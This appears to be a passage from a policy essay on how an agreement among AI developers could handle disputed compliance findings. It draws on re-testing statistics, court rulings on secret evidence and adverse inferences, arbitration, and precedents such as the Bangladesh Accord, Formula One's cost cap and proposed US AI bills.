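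Scoring a saved model again takes much less computation, because the model only has to process the test text once. A second evaluator could probably settle a dispute over the 0.69 figure within days. The evaluator should use a new text of the agreed kind, because a second test with the same flaws as the first would add little evidence.

The second score will differ slightly from the first. Even with the same model and text, chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. A new text adds more variation. Suppose again that the limit is 0.70 and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the first score was 0.69 and the second is 0.695, which side has won the dispute?

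The agreement could uphold the finding only if the re-test alone gives 0.69 or lower. Under that rule, the developer would be cleared. Alternatively, the evaluators could average the two scores and uphold the finding if the average is at least two standard errors below the limit, which for two scores means about 0.693 or lower. The average here is 0.6925, so the developer would lose.

| Chance that the finding survives, if the first score was 0.69 | Re-test must be 0.69 or lower | Average must be 0.693 or lower |
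|---|---|---|
| True score is 0.70 (compliant) | 2% | About 20% |
| True score is 0.69 (violation) | 50% | About 88% |

Either rule is defensible, but the members must choose one before they know whom it will help. They must also set the number of re-tests. If one clean result were enough to end the case under the stricter rule, a developer with a true score of 0.69 would have a seven-in-eight chance of clearing itself within three attempts.

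Capability tests vary more, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves about half of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 tasks. The agreement should therefore specify the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and how much computing power the model may use. A second evaluator might also draw out more ability than the first did, so a re-test can strengthen the case against the developer.

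Preserving the evidence can conflict with safety. Deleting a model past the limit would remedy the violation, but nobody could test the model again. The developer should instead seal it until the dispute ends, and an outsider should hold one of the keys needed to open it.

### A hearing and a decision with reasons

The developer also needs a hearing, because a re-test can't settle what the agreement means or whether the intermediary saw enough evidence. The hearing can be limited to the people who ran the tests, the engineers who trained the model, and somebody to argue for each side. The agreement's other members don't have to attend, which protects the accused developer's secrets.

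*Kadi II* offers a useful minimum standard for the decision. The European Court of Justice held that the authority must examine the accused person's reply carefully and impartially and give individual, specific and concrete reasons, but doesn't have to answer every comment in detail. One reason can be enough to uphold the decision if it is specific, supported by evidence and sufficient by itself.

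The judges based this last rule on the preventive purpose of freezing assets. The rule would work for a decision to inspect a developer more closely, but it would be less fair for a payment based on the number of breaches, because the payment should shrink if one finding of breach turns out to be mistaken.

Evidence can also become too old. One of the committee's reasons was that in 1992 Kadi had hired a man with alleged links to Osama bin Laden. The judges accepted that this might have justified freezing Kadi's assets in 2002, but found that it was no longer enough in 2008. Likewise, a breach in one quarter shouldn't lead to another noncompliance verdict in the next without new evidence.

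A person who wins such a case is entitled to a judgment that treats the measure as if it had never existed, partly because this may restore their reputation. An intermediary that loses an appeal should withdraw its verdict and tell everyone who received it.

### Evidence the accused may not see

Sometimes the intermediary has to protect the source of an accusation. An employee might report an undeclared training run that only four people knew about, or a rival might pass on something it heard from a supplier. The accused developer may work out who spoke if it learns the details, but without them it may be unable to show that the source was lying or mistaken. The intermediary may also struggle to judge the source. Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find national intelligence harder to verify, and that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved in a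 violation and how loyal they are.

The leading European ruling on secret evidence is the European Court of Human Rights' 2009 judgment in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. They could appeal to a special tribunal, which heard some of the evidence without them or their lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer appointed to represent the detainee's interests, took their place. The advocate could question witnesses and argue for more disclosure, but needed the tribunal's permission to contact the detainee after seeing the secret evidence.

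The judges accepted that some evidence had to remain secret, but held that an advocate could do little for a detainee who did not know enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. The duty to tell the detainee that much is called the gist requirement. A man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, for example, could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him. The procedure was unfair if the government made only general assertions and the tribunal relied solely or decisively on secret evidence.

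The judges examined this point in the cases of nine detainees. Five lost because the government had given them details such as specific meetings, documents and equipment. The other four won because they had been given too little to answer. The government had told two of them little more than that they belonged to extremist groups. The other two had seen evidence about money they had moved or raised, but not the evidence that supposedly linked it to terrorism.

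The same thing could easily happen in an AI dispute. An intermediary might tell a developer that one of its data centres used more power in September than its declared work explains, but withhold a whistleblower's statement that the extra power went into a forbidden training run. The developer could then discuss its electricity use but could not answer the accusation. A better gist would include the allegation that a named data centre ran an undeclared training job from 3 to 20 September. The developer could then produce records of what its computers were doing on those dates.

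A gist this specific might identify the whistleblower if very few people knew the dates. The safest course is to use the tip only to decide where to look. The verdict can rest on the data centre's own records if the intermediary finds the run there, but otherwise it should not issue a verdict on the tip alone. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar rule that a criminal conviction must not rest solely or decisively on anonymous statements.

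Special advocates could help the developer answer evidence that the intermediary must keep secret, but the British system bans them from communicating with the accused once they have seen it. Nine of the thirteen serving advocates told a parliamentary committee that this ban made it very difficult to represent people. The ban would be even more harmful in a technical dispute, where perhaps only the developer's own engineers can explain an odd entry in a log. Under an earlier Canadian procedure, the advocate stayed in touch with the accused even after seeing the secret evidence. This would suit AI disputes better, particularly if whoever hears the case checks beforehand that the advocate's questions don't reveal the source.

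Courts do not require a gist in every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an employment case, the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that the government did not have to provide one. The claimant had much less at stake than a person facing indefinite detention. An agreement could make a similar distinction by letting the intermediary order an extra inspection without giving a gist, but requiring a gist before it imposes a payment or releases the other members from their promises.

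A rival may refuse to show the intermediary more than a summary of its intelligence. The European Commission was in that position with Kadi, because it had received the UN committee's summary of reasons but none of the evidence behind it. The judges did not fault the Commission for failing to disclose evidence it didn't have. *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (European Sanctions, 2013) explains that Kadi won because nobody had substantiated any of the reasons with evidence. An intermediary can investigate based on a rival's summary, but should give the summary no weight in the verdict if the rival won't support it with evidence.

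### When the accused withholds the evidence

Disputes may arise more often over evidence that the accused developer withholds than over secret sources. One response is to draw an adverse inference, which means treating a refusal to supply evidence as a sign that it would be unfavourable to the developer.

In a World Trade Organization (WTO) case, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional aircraft. The panel asked Canada for the terms on which its export credit agency had financed one transaction. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made a case that needed an answer and that the panel's procedures did not adequately protect confidential business information.

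The Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 1999. A panel may need the information to decide whether there is a case to answer, and a party that could make that decision itself would control the inquiry. The confidentiality argument was weak because Canada had proposed the protective procedures, and the panel had adopted them with only one change. Canada also joined Brazil in asking for the same procedures on appeal.

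The Appellate Body held that panels may draw adverse inferences, but only when the facts as a whole reasonably support them. Such inferences are conclusions about the evidence and are not meant to punish. Nobody had suggested that the information did not exist or was irrelevant, and Canada apparently had it. The Appellate Body wrote that it might well have drawn the inference itself. But it did not think the panel had made a legal error by declining to, so it left the finding of "not proven" in place.

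Canada had therefore withheld the information and still won on this point. In its submission in a later WTO case, Brazil counted 26 places where the first panel's report cited Canada's refusals to provide specific documents. Brazil had an interest in making Canada look uncooperative, but a party does seem to have little reason to hand over damaging evidence if the panel is free to decide whether to draw an adverse inference from a refusal. Developers who want refusals to have consequences should state those consequences in the agreement.

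A refusal to hand over evidence is stronger evidence of a violation when fewer compliant developers would also refuse. Suppose the probability of a violation starts at 5%, and 80% of violators would refuse to hand over a particular training log. If 40% of compliant developers would refuse too, because the log shows how they train their models, a refusal raises the probability of a violation only to about 10%. Suppose instead that the intermediary offers to read the log in a secure room at the developer's offices, and that 80% of violators would still refuse but only 2% of compliant developers would. A refusal then raises the probability to about 68%.

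The intermediary should offer the developer a secure way to show the evidence before it reads much into the developer's refusal. It should also warn the developer, as the WTO's Appellate Body recommended, that refusing may lead to an adverse inference. Even then, the inference would be unfair if the request went far beyond the dispute, if the developer had offered another reliable way to answer the same question, or if the developer could not legally share the record, for example because it came from classified work for a government.

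Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could presume a violation when a developer refuses inspection, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. When the developer has real secrets to protect, the second option is more accurate. The attestation would state that the developer refused an inspection it had agreed to, which is probably not in dispute. The agreement could then impose a payment or closer inspection without anyone having to guess whether the model exceeded the limit.

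A developer might also hold back its best evidence until the appeal. The WTO's rules for certain subsidy cases discourage this, because a panel should not ordinarily request missing information that would help the party that unreasonably withheld it. A strict version of that rule could be dangerous in an AI agreement. If a late log proved that the developer complied, excluding it might release five companies from a safety limit because of a verdict known to be wrong. Admitting the log and charging the developer for the delay would be better.

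### Who has to prove what?

The intermediary should have to prove a violation, because a developer can't prove that it has no secret training run anywhere in the world. In *Kadi II*, the European Court of Justice likewise required the authority to show that its reasons were well founded, rather than requiring Kadi to disprove them. The authority had to produce enough evidence to support the reasons it gave, but not all the underlying evidence.

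It makes sense to require the developer to prove any exception it claims, because it has the relevant evidence. It might argue, for example, that its model was an exempt research experiment, or that its monitoring method has already reached the milestone that ends the limit. If the developer refuses to supply other records, the intermediary still has to prove the violation, but the refusal is one more fact to weigh against the developer. The WTO's Appellate Body likewise treated the burden of proof and the drawing of inferences as separate matters.

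A developer that wants a clean attestation should have to supply enough evidence that it complied, because the other members will rely on the attestation as a statement of compliance. Similarly, an intermediary must prove a violation before issuing a noncompliance verdict. If neither has enough evidence, the attestation should record that the intermediary could not determine compliance.

The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the consequence because of the harm that mistakes cause, as discussed earlier. Lawyers already have names for different levels of certainty, but courts rarely attach numbers to them, so the percentages here are rough.

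| Legal standard | Approximate certainty | Possible use in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Well below 50% | Closer inspection |
| Balance of probabilities | More than 50% | A payment |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Perhaps 75% | Expulsion |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% or more | Releasing the other members from their promises |

A proper gist matters more when the standard of proof is low, because someone who can lose on a suspicion needs to know exactly what the suspicion is. Britain had to show only reasonable grounds for its suspicions about the detainees, and the European Union could also list people on suspicion, if the suspicion was justified.

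The highest standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, may be impossible to meet for some violations. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. An intermediary might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular saved model scores below the limit, but it can't yet be as sure that it has seen every model.

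### When rivals punish one of their own

Competitors that jointly penalise another company may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) is the leading case on whether they must give that company a hearing. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas. Neither belonged to the exchange, but they relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. The exchange gave the lines temporary approval in 1958. In February 1959, without warning, it ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote letters and travelled to New York to ask why, but the exchange repeatedly told him its policy was not to give reasons. One of his firms soon stopped operating.

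The justices held that cutting the lines was a group boycott, which would ordinarily be illegal without further inquiry. The exchange argued that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to police its members' dealings. The justices accepted that the Act could justify some restraints on competition, but not one that the exchange imposed without telling Silver the charges and letting him reply. They therefore found the exchange liable without considering whether it had good reasons for distrusting Silver.

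The justices also explained that a hearing is useful because an accuser that has to state its case is less likely to make charges it can't support, and the accused can often explain away one-sided information. The exchange worried that its informants might face defamation suits, but the justices replied that it could limit attendance to the parties and the necessary witnesses. The exchange's members had agreed to its rules in advance, but that didn't help its case. Developers therefore can't assume that signing a safety agreement makes every later penalty lawful.

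In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what *Silver* requires. A wholesale cooperative owned by about 100 office supply retailers expelled one of them, Pacific, in 1978 without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative, but lost its share of the profits, which had come to about $10,000 that year. A lower court relied on *Silver* to hold that the lack of a hearing made the expulsion automatically illegal.

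The justices disagreed. *Silver* had depended on a statute that gave the exchange a duty to regulate itself, which the cooperative did not have. Competition law does not itself require joint ventures to provide a hearing, and whether one was held does not determine whether an expulsion is an illegal boycott. Courts should presume that an expulsion of this kind is illegal only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something its competitors need. Otherwise, they should examine its actual effect on competition.

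Like the cooperative, an agreement among AI developers would have no statute requiring its members to police one another, but its members might have market power closer to the stock exchange's. The riskiest penalty would be a joint refusal to supply the accused developer with something essential, such as chips or cloud computing. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, makes chips that other companies use to train their models. A court might condemn such a boycott however fair the appeal had been. Closer inspection of the developer is less likely to cause legal trouble. Releasing the other members from a limit on training also differs from a boycott, because it leaves them freer to compete and doesn't cut the accused off from anything.

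Fair procedure may still matter under other laws. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Silver* that many state courts had held private associations liable for denying people procedural safeguards, without asking whether the action itself was justified. Depending on the state and the contract, the members could owe damages for denying a developer those safeguards, even if the developer had broken its promise.

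## Who should decide the appeal?

A hearing protects an accused developer only if whoever conducts it is willing and able to overturn the verdict. The obvious candidates are the intermediary's own review board, a vote of the members, a standing panel of experts, commercial arbitrators, a regulator and a court.

An appeal body can re-examine the facts itself, ordering a re-test and replacing a score of 0.69 with its own. Or it can ask only whether the intermediary followed the rules and reached a conclusion that a reasonable evaluator could have reached. The narrower review is faster and exposes fewer secrets, but it leaves many honest mistakes uncorrected.

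In the earlier example, with violations in 5% of periods, one test produced 450 correct verdicts of noncompliance and 190 mistaken ones in every 10,000 attestations. Suppose every accused developer appeals to a body that examines the facts afresh, and that this body overturns 80% of the mistaken verdicts and 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 405 correct verdicts and 38 mistaken ones, so 91% are right, up from 70%. A body that looks only at procedure might overturn a tenth of all verdicts, whether or not the developer complied. That would leave 405 correct verdicts and 171 mistaken ones, and the share that are right would still be 70% because both kinds were overturned at the same rate. Procedural review may still make the intermediary more careful.

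The times in this table are rough estimates for a dispute about one model.

| Who decides | Who appoints them | What they can review | How they handle secrets | Time | How the ruling takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary's review board | The intermediary | Facts afresh, if its rules allow | Nobody new sees them | Days or weeks | The intermediary confirms or withdraws its verdict |
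| Vote of the members | Nobody; each member votes | Anything, in theory | Badly, because the voters are rivals | Days or weeks | Under the members' contract |
| Standing expert panel | The members jointly, before any dispute | Facts afresh | A few vetted people see them | Two to six weeks | Under the contract, which a court can enforce |
| Commercial arbitration | Usually each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third | Facts and law afresh | Private hearings, with secrecy terms the parties set | Six months if expedited, often two years if not | Through courts in more than 170 countries |
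| Regulator | The government | Whatever the statute allows | Officials see them under secrecy laws | Weeks or months | Orders and fines |
| Court | The state | Facts afresh in an ordinary lawsuit, mostly legality when reviewing someone else's decision | A judge can seal evidence, but openness is the norm | Often more than a year | A judgment, which can be hard to enforce abroad |

### Judges with a stake in the result

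An internal review board is the quickest option because its members work where the evidence is already held. It could catch a wrong token correction or a mislabelled model in an afternoon. Similarly, ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires that people who had no part in a certification decision decide the appeal against it, or at least review and approve the result.

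But the board's members would still work for the intermediary that made the accusation, which has a reason to defend the verdict because its own reputation is at stake. An internal board therefore makes sense as an early check, but not as the last one.

A vote by the members is worse. In a group of six, all five voters compete with the accused, and some may want a guilty verdict for their own reasons. Others might acquit a developer they believed guilty because they wanted the agreement to survive or expected to need the same favour later. The voters also couldn't judge a disputed score without seeing the evidence the intermediary exists to keep from them. Under American competition law, a penalty is harder to defend if a company's rivals chose it than if an outsider did.

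Members have a legitimate say in what the agreement should require in future. If most of them think research models deserve an exemption, they can add one for the next quarter, but they shouldn't create it by acquitting a developer that broke the existing rule.

### Experts on call

A standing panel would avoid most of these conflicts if the members appointed it before anyone was accused, because nobody would yet know whom an appointment would help. It could include people who measure models, people who understand data centres and at least one lawyer. In a dispute over a score, the panel could choose the test text, watch the re-test and rule within days of seeing the result.

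Lawyers call this kind of procedure expert determination. The parties agree by contract that an expert's answer will bind them, and a court can hold them to it. In British construction, a statute provides a similar procedure. Since 1998, either side of most construction contracts has been able to send a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The decision binds both sides unless a court, an arbitrator or a later settlement replaces it. Building disputes can involve thousands of documents, so a similar deadline seems realistic for a dispute about one model.

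Independent experts would be hard to find, because many of the people who know how to train or test a frontier model have worked for a member developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The members could appoint a roster of perhaps fifteen people and exclude from each case anyone with ties to the accused developer. But ties to its rivals matter too, and excluding everyone with a tie to any member might leave only people who don't understand the evidence. Disclosure of ties, long fixed terms and a temporary ban on working for a member after leaving the roster would reduce the problem but not remove it.

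Unlike a private panel, a regulator can force a company to hand over documents. But six companies can't give a government agency new powers by signing a contract. They would need a law, or an agency willing to act within its existing powers. A government may also be a large customer of the accused developer, or want its country's companies to move faster.

Courts are more independent of the industry than the other candidates, and the private options need them when a loser refuses to comply. A judge can appoint a neutral expert and seal trade secrets. But a full trial is too slow for a quarterly promise, and many judges would have to learn technical concepts such as log-perplexity during the case. Courts are better suited to deciding whether somebody else conducted a fair appeal.

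### How arbitration works

Arbitration is a private trial that the parties have consented to, usually in a contract they signed before the dispute arose. Arbitrators generally have no power over anyone who hasn't consented. A good arbitration clause states which disputes it covers, how many arbitrators hear them, which procedural rules apply, and which city is the legal seat. The courts of the seat supervise the arbitration, even if hearings happen elsewhere.

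One side starts an arbitration by sending the other a notice of its claim. If there are three arbitrators, each side usually names one, those two choose a president, and an outside institution fills any seat left empty. The arbitrators set a timetable, read written arguments and documents, and question witnesses and experts at a hearing. They then issue an award, a binding decision that normally includes reasons.

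In an agreement among six developers, the accused developer and the intermediary are the natural opponents in an appeal, but the ruling may also release the other five developers from their promise. If the ruling did not bind those five, one of them could start a second case about the same model. All six should therefore agree from the start to accept the result, whoever takes part in the hearing.

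The Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards, usually called the New York Convention, makes arbitration awards enforceable across borders. More than 170 countries have joined since its adoption in 1958, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. The winner can take the award to a court in a country where the loser has assets. That court must enforce it without rehearing the case, unless one of a few exceptions applies.

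The loser can resist enforcement by proving that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that it had no proper notice or chance to present its case, or that the arbitrators ruled on something outside the agreement. It can also show that the tribunal or procedure differed from what the parties had agreed, that the award is not yet binding, or that a court at the seat has set the award aside. The enforcing court can also refuse on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if enforcement would violate public policy.

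A court at the seat can set an award aside only on similarly narrow grounds. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, these are mainly corruption or fraud, evident partiality, serious procedural misconduct and arbitrators exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the contract is not enough. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court wrote that an arbitrator's reading of a contract holds "however good, bad, or ugly". In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), it ruled that parties cannot use their contract to widen a court's review under the Act. Developers who want protection against a badly mistaken award would have to provide for an appeal to a second set of arbitrators. Court review is slightly broader in England, where parties can appeal on a point of English law unless they have excluded that right.

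Challenges to an arbitration award for bias sometimes succeed. In February 2020, the Swiss-based Court of Arbitration for Sport banned the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang for eight years over a disrupted drug test. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court set the award aside that December because the tribunal's president had posted tweets that cast doubt on his impartiality towards Chinese people. A new tribunal imposed a ban of four years and three months. An award in an AI dispute could be set aside for the same reason if an arbitrator had spent years posting about one of the companies.

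An agreement that broke competition law would still be illegal if an arbitrator upheld it. In *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an award that violates the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, if it would annul awards for breaching its own public policy.

Not every ruling would need a court to enforce it. If the contract lets the other members leave once the arbitrators uphold a verdict, they can do so without going to court. Courts matter more when the accused refuses to make a payment, admit inspectors or seal a model. Enforcement abroad matters little for six American companies, but it could matter a great deal if a Chinese developer joined.

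Arbitration happens in private, but the parties don't always have to keep it confidential. Whether they do depends on the contract, the arbitration rules and the law of the seat. An award may also end up in a public court file when somebody tries to enforce it. The arbitrators could put any reasons that reveal training methods in a separate confidential annex.

The main weakness of arbitration is that it is slow. The International Chamber of Commerce, which administers many large commercial cases, has an expedited procedure that aims for an award within six months of the first case-management meeting. At the rate OpenAI's published scores have improved since February, log-perplexity would fall by almost 0.08 in those six months. Arbitration can be faster if arbitrators are already available. At the Olympic Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport keeps a group of them on hand and aims to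 rule within 24 hours of an application. Those cases usually concern one athlete and a short set of facts, and a dispute over a single score might also involve few facts.

### Two fashion brands in The Hague

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh is probably the closest private precedent, because it bound competing companies to independent inspections and let others enforce those companies' promises. Brands and trade unions created it in May 2013, weeks after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. According to *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, a study of the resulting cases, over 200 fashion companies from more than 20 countries joined the Accord.

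Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs, and had to negotiate commercial terms that made those repairs affordable. A dispute went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, whose awards were enforceable under the New York Convention.

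Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this process against one brand in July 2016 and another in October 2016. They claimed that the brands had failed to make suppliers fix dangerous factories by the deadlines and had not helped make the repairs financially possible. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered both cases, and the same three arbitrators heard them.

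The arbitration clause left out a great deal, including rules for running a case. It referred to a model law that the United Nations had written for countries to adopt as legislation, so the parties had to agree on separate UN arbitration rules before they could proceed. They also argued about timing. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Case No. 2016-36 & 37*, the brands wanted until late May 2017 to finish their written arguments on two preliminary issues, partly to consult lawyers in Bangladesh and the Netherlands.

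The tribunal ruled on both issues on 4 September 2017, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). The brands had argued that the claims were inadmissible because the steering committee had never decided them on their merits, so there was nothing to appeal. The tribunal rejected this argument and let the cases continue. If the brands had won, their side of the committee could have prevented any arbitration by refusing to agree. An AI agreement should avoid this argument by giving the first decision-maker a deadline and allowing an appeal once the deadline passes.

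The other issue was confidentiality. The unions wanted the cases open, and the brands wanted them private. The tribunal recognised a genuine public interest in the dispute, but also that the brands were private companies. It let the public know that the cases existed and how they were progressing, but kept the brands' identities secret. The published order leaves their names blank. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2017) set out detailed rules a month later.

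No tribunal decided whether the brands had broken their promises. The first brand settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million would help repair more than 150 factories and $300,000 would go to the unions' fund for supply-chain workers. The arbitrations formally ended in July 2018, two years after the first claim.

The threat of a binding award probably helped the unions get the money, since the brands settled after losing on admissibility and before a hearing planned for March 2018. But fourteen months passed between the first claim and the ruling that the tribunal could hear it. That delay would be far too long for a dispute over a limit on training. When brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, they specified the UN arbitration rules, The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator.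 AI developers could copy those details from the beginning.

Because the unions in the Accord didn't sell clothes, they could also bring a case against a brand without seeking an advantage over a competitor or fearing that the brand would accuse them next. An agreement among AI developers would have no such party, so the intermediary would have to defend its verdict itself, or the members would need to fund another body to do so.

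### What Red Bull paid for overspending

Since 2021, an agreement among Formula One teams has required them to keep most of their spending under an annual cap, which was $145 million before adjustments in the first year. Each team submits its accounts to the Cost Cap Administration, a department of the FIA, the sport's governing body.

If the department thinks a team has broken the rules, it can offer an accepted breach agreement, in which the team admits the breach, takes a penalty and gives up its right to appeal. Otherwise the case goes to an adjudication panel of independent judges elected by the FIA's member clubs, and then, on appeal, to the FIA's International Court of Appeal. A guilty team has a strong reason to settle, because only the judges can deduct championship points or lower its future cap.

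On 10 October 2022, the FIA announced that Red Bull had broken the 2021 rules. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 October, and the FIA published a summary two days later. Red Bull had wrongly excluded or adjusted 13 kinds of cost, including catering and some employment taxes, and so understated its spending by £5.6 million. It had exceeded the cap by £1.864 million, or 1.6%. The FIA added that correct treatment of a tax credit would have reduced the excess to about £433,000, or 0.37%. It found no evidence of bad faith or dishonesty.

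Red Bull paid $7 million, roughly three times the larger figure, and lost 10% of its permitted wind-tunnel and computer testing for a year. Its driver Max Verstappen kept the 2021 title, which he had won in the last race of the season. The team's principal, Christian Horner, called the penalty draconian.

Rivals thought the penalty was too light. Before the settlement, Zak Brown of McLaren had written to the FIA that overspending amounted to cheating. He proposed cutting the offender's next budget by twice the excess and its testing by 20%. After the settlement, Ferrari objected that Red Bull's budget was unchanged, so the team could spend what it saved on testing elsewhere. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, so the penalty didn't look severe, though the car might have been even faster without it.

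Still, this dispute went better than the one over Ferrari's secret settlement two years earlier. The rivals knew the rule, the amounts and the penalty, so they could argue about whether the penalty was right without guessing what had happened. The FIA disclosed these facts without publishing the team's accounts.

The penalty did not come until more than ten months after the season ended. The other teams, whose promises to limit their own spending depended on enforcement, could not vote on the settlement or appeal it. Giving them a veto would have let competitors set a rival's penalty. For AI developers, it would be safer to let the intermediary and the accused developer settle, but require an independent panel to approve the terms and publish a summary to the members.

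### Appeals that rarely succeed

Appeals can also come from people who think a clean report is wrong. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) owns the blue label that marks fish from sustainable fisheries. A fishery that wants the label hires an independent certifier to assess it. Under its objections procedure, the MSC appoints an independent adjudicator, usually an experienced lawyer, to hear challenges from conservation groups and other interested parties that disagree with the certifier.

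The objector must show a serious procedural irregularity, a failure to consider important information, or a score that no reasonable certifier could have given. The adjudicator can then send the matter back to the certifier to reconsider, but doesn't reassess whether the fishery is sustainable.

By 2013, objectors had brought 19 formal cases, and only one had stopped a fishery from being certified, according to a review led by Claire Christian of the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition. Christian's team blamed lenient standards that gave certifiers and adjudicators too much discretion. Some team members belonged to groups that had lost objections, so they weren't neutral, but the count is easy to check. It leaves out smaller successes, such as when an objection leads a certifier to change its scores or attach conditions to the certificate.

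Objectors have won since, as in 2015, when an objection stopped the Spanish company Echebastar from certifying its Indian Ocean tuna fishery. Echebastar applied again, an adjudicator dismissed the new objections, and the company received a certificate in 2018.

A success rate of about 5% could mean that the certifiers were nearly always right, or that the adjudicators applied a test that certifiers nearly always pass. A reasonable evaluator can still produce a wrong score. If an AI appeal body had to uphold any score that a reasonable evaluator might have produced, it would uphold 0.69 even if the best estimate were 0.70, because the measurement error in the example is easily larger than the difference.

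The MSC's procedure also raises the question of who may appeal. If only the accused can, every appeal will push towards fewer noncompliance verdicts, and nobody will correct a false negative. Members could have a right to challenge a clean attestation. They would usually know too little to argue the case, but the appeal body could examine the evidence on their behalf. Without some limit, a developer could use such challenges to keep a competitor's engineers busy, so challengers might have to pay a deposit that they lose if the challenge is frivolous.

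### What the American bills would do

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several systems of independent verification for AI, but none had become law by early December. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details what would follow an adverse finding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July.

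The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks adequately. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was carrying out the recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the department a summary that included the verifier's opinion.

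This procedure is for fixing problems, and it offers little help to a developer that thinks the verifier is wrong. The bill contains no express right to appeal a finding. A senior Commerce official could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first, but the developer couldn't insist on one. Only government officials could ask for a review of redactions in the published report. The same Commerce official would have 30 days to decide whether the redactions were justified, and could read the full text in private. Readers would at least get a decision from someone other than the developer, which METR's readers did not get in November.

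The developer would get more protection if the Secretary of Commerce ordered it to stop. The bill would allow such an order when developing or using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that believed a model posed such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless there was no time.

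The developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer and make the final determination, so the accuser would effectively judge the appeal. Except on constitutional claims, no court could intervene until the Secretary issued a final order. A federal court in Washington could then review that order, but mainly for whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, so nobody outside the Commerce Department would re-examine the technical facts.

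This is defensible for a government facing an imminent catastrophe, because a long factual appeal might outlast the danger. The provisional order would also expire within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The same approach would give the accuser too much control in a private agreement about a score of 0.69.

The bill is stricter about bad verifiers than about bad findings. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, departed from its approved plan in a way that materially impaired its work, used methods that technology had made obsolete, or approved models that turned out to be inadequately controlled. Expert panels would advise on revocation. The bill provides no special appeal for the verifier either, although federal administrative law usually lets a company challenge the loss of a licence in court.

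An earlier discussion draft from the same two sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was even harsher, since a verifier would have lost its licence if a model it verified fell short, whatever the reason. The July bill added a defence for a verifier that had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make. This is sensible, since a verifier can't force a developer to act. But it also gives the verifier a reason to report every possible weakness, because a warning on file may save its licence later. Neither text specifically punishes a verifier for raising too many false alarms.

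The July bill would partly balance this by protecting verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Plaintiffs could still sue for wilful misconduct over a death or serious injury, but would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The protection covers losses from a catastrophe, so it wouldn't help a verifier if a developer sued it over a false accusation.

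Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals from early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and like the FRONTIER Act it relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. A developer that disputed their findings would be disputing the government from the start, which makes a right to go to an independent court more important.

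### A right of appeal without a judge

Article 44 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that an appeal procedure be available against the decisions of notified bodies. These are outside certifiers for certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their bodies or faces. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision.

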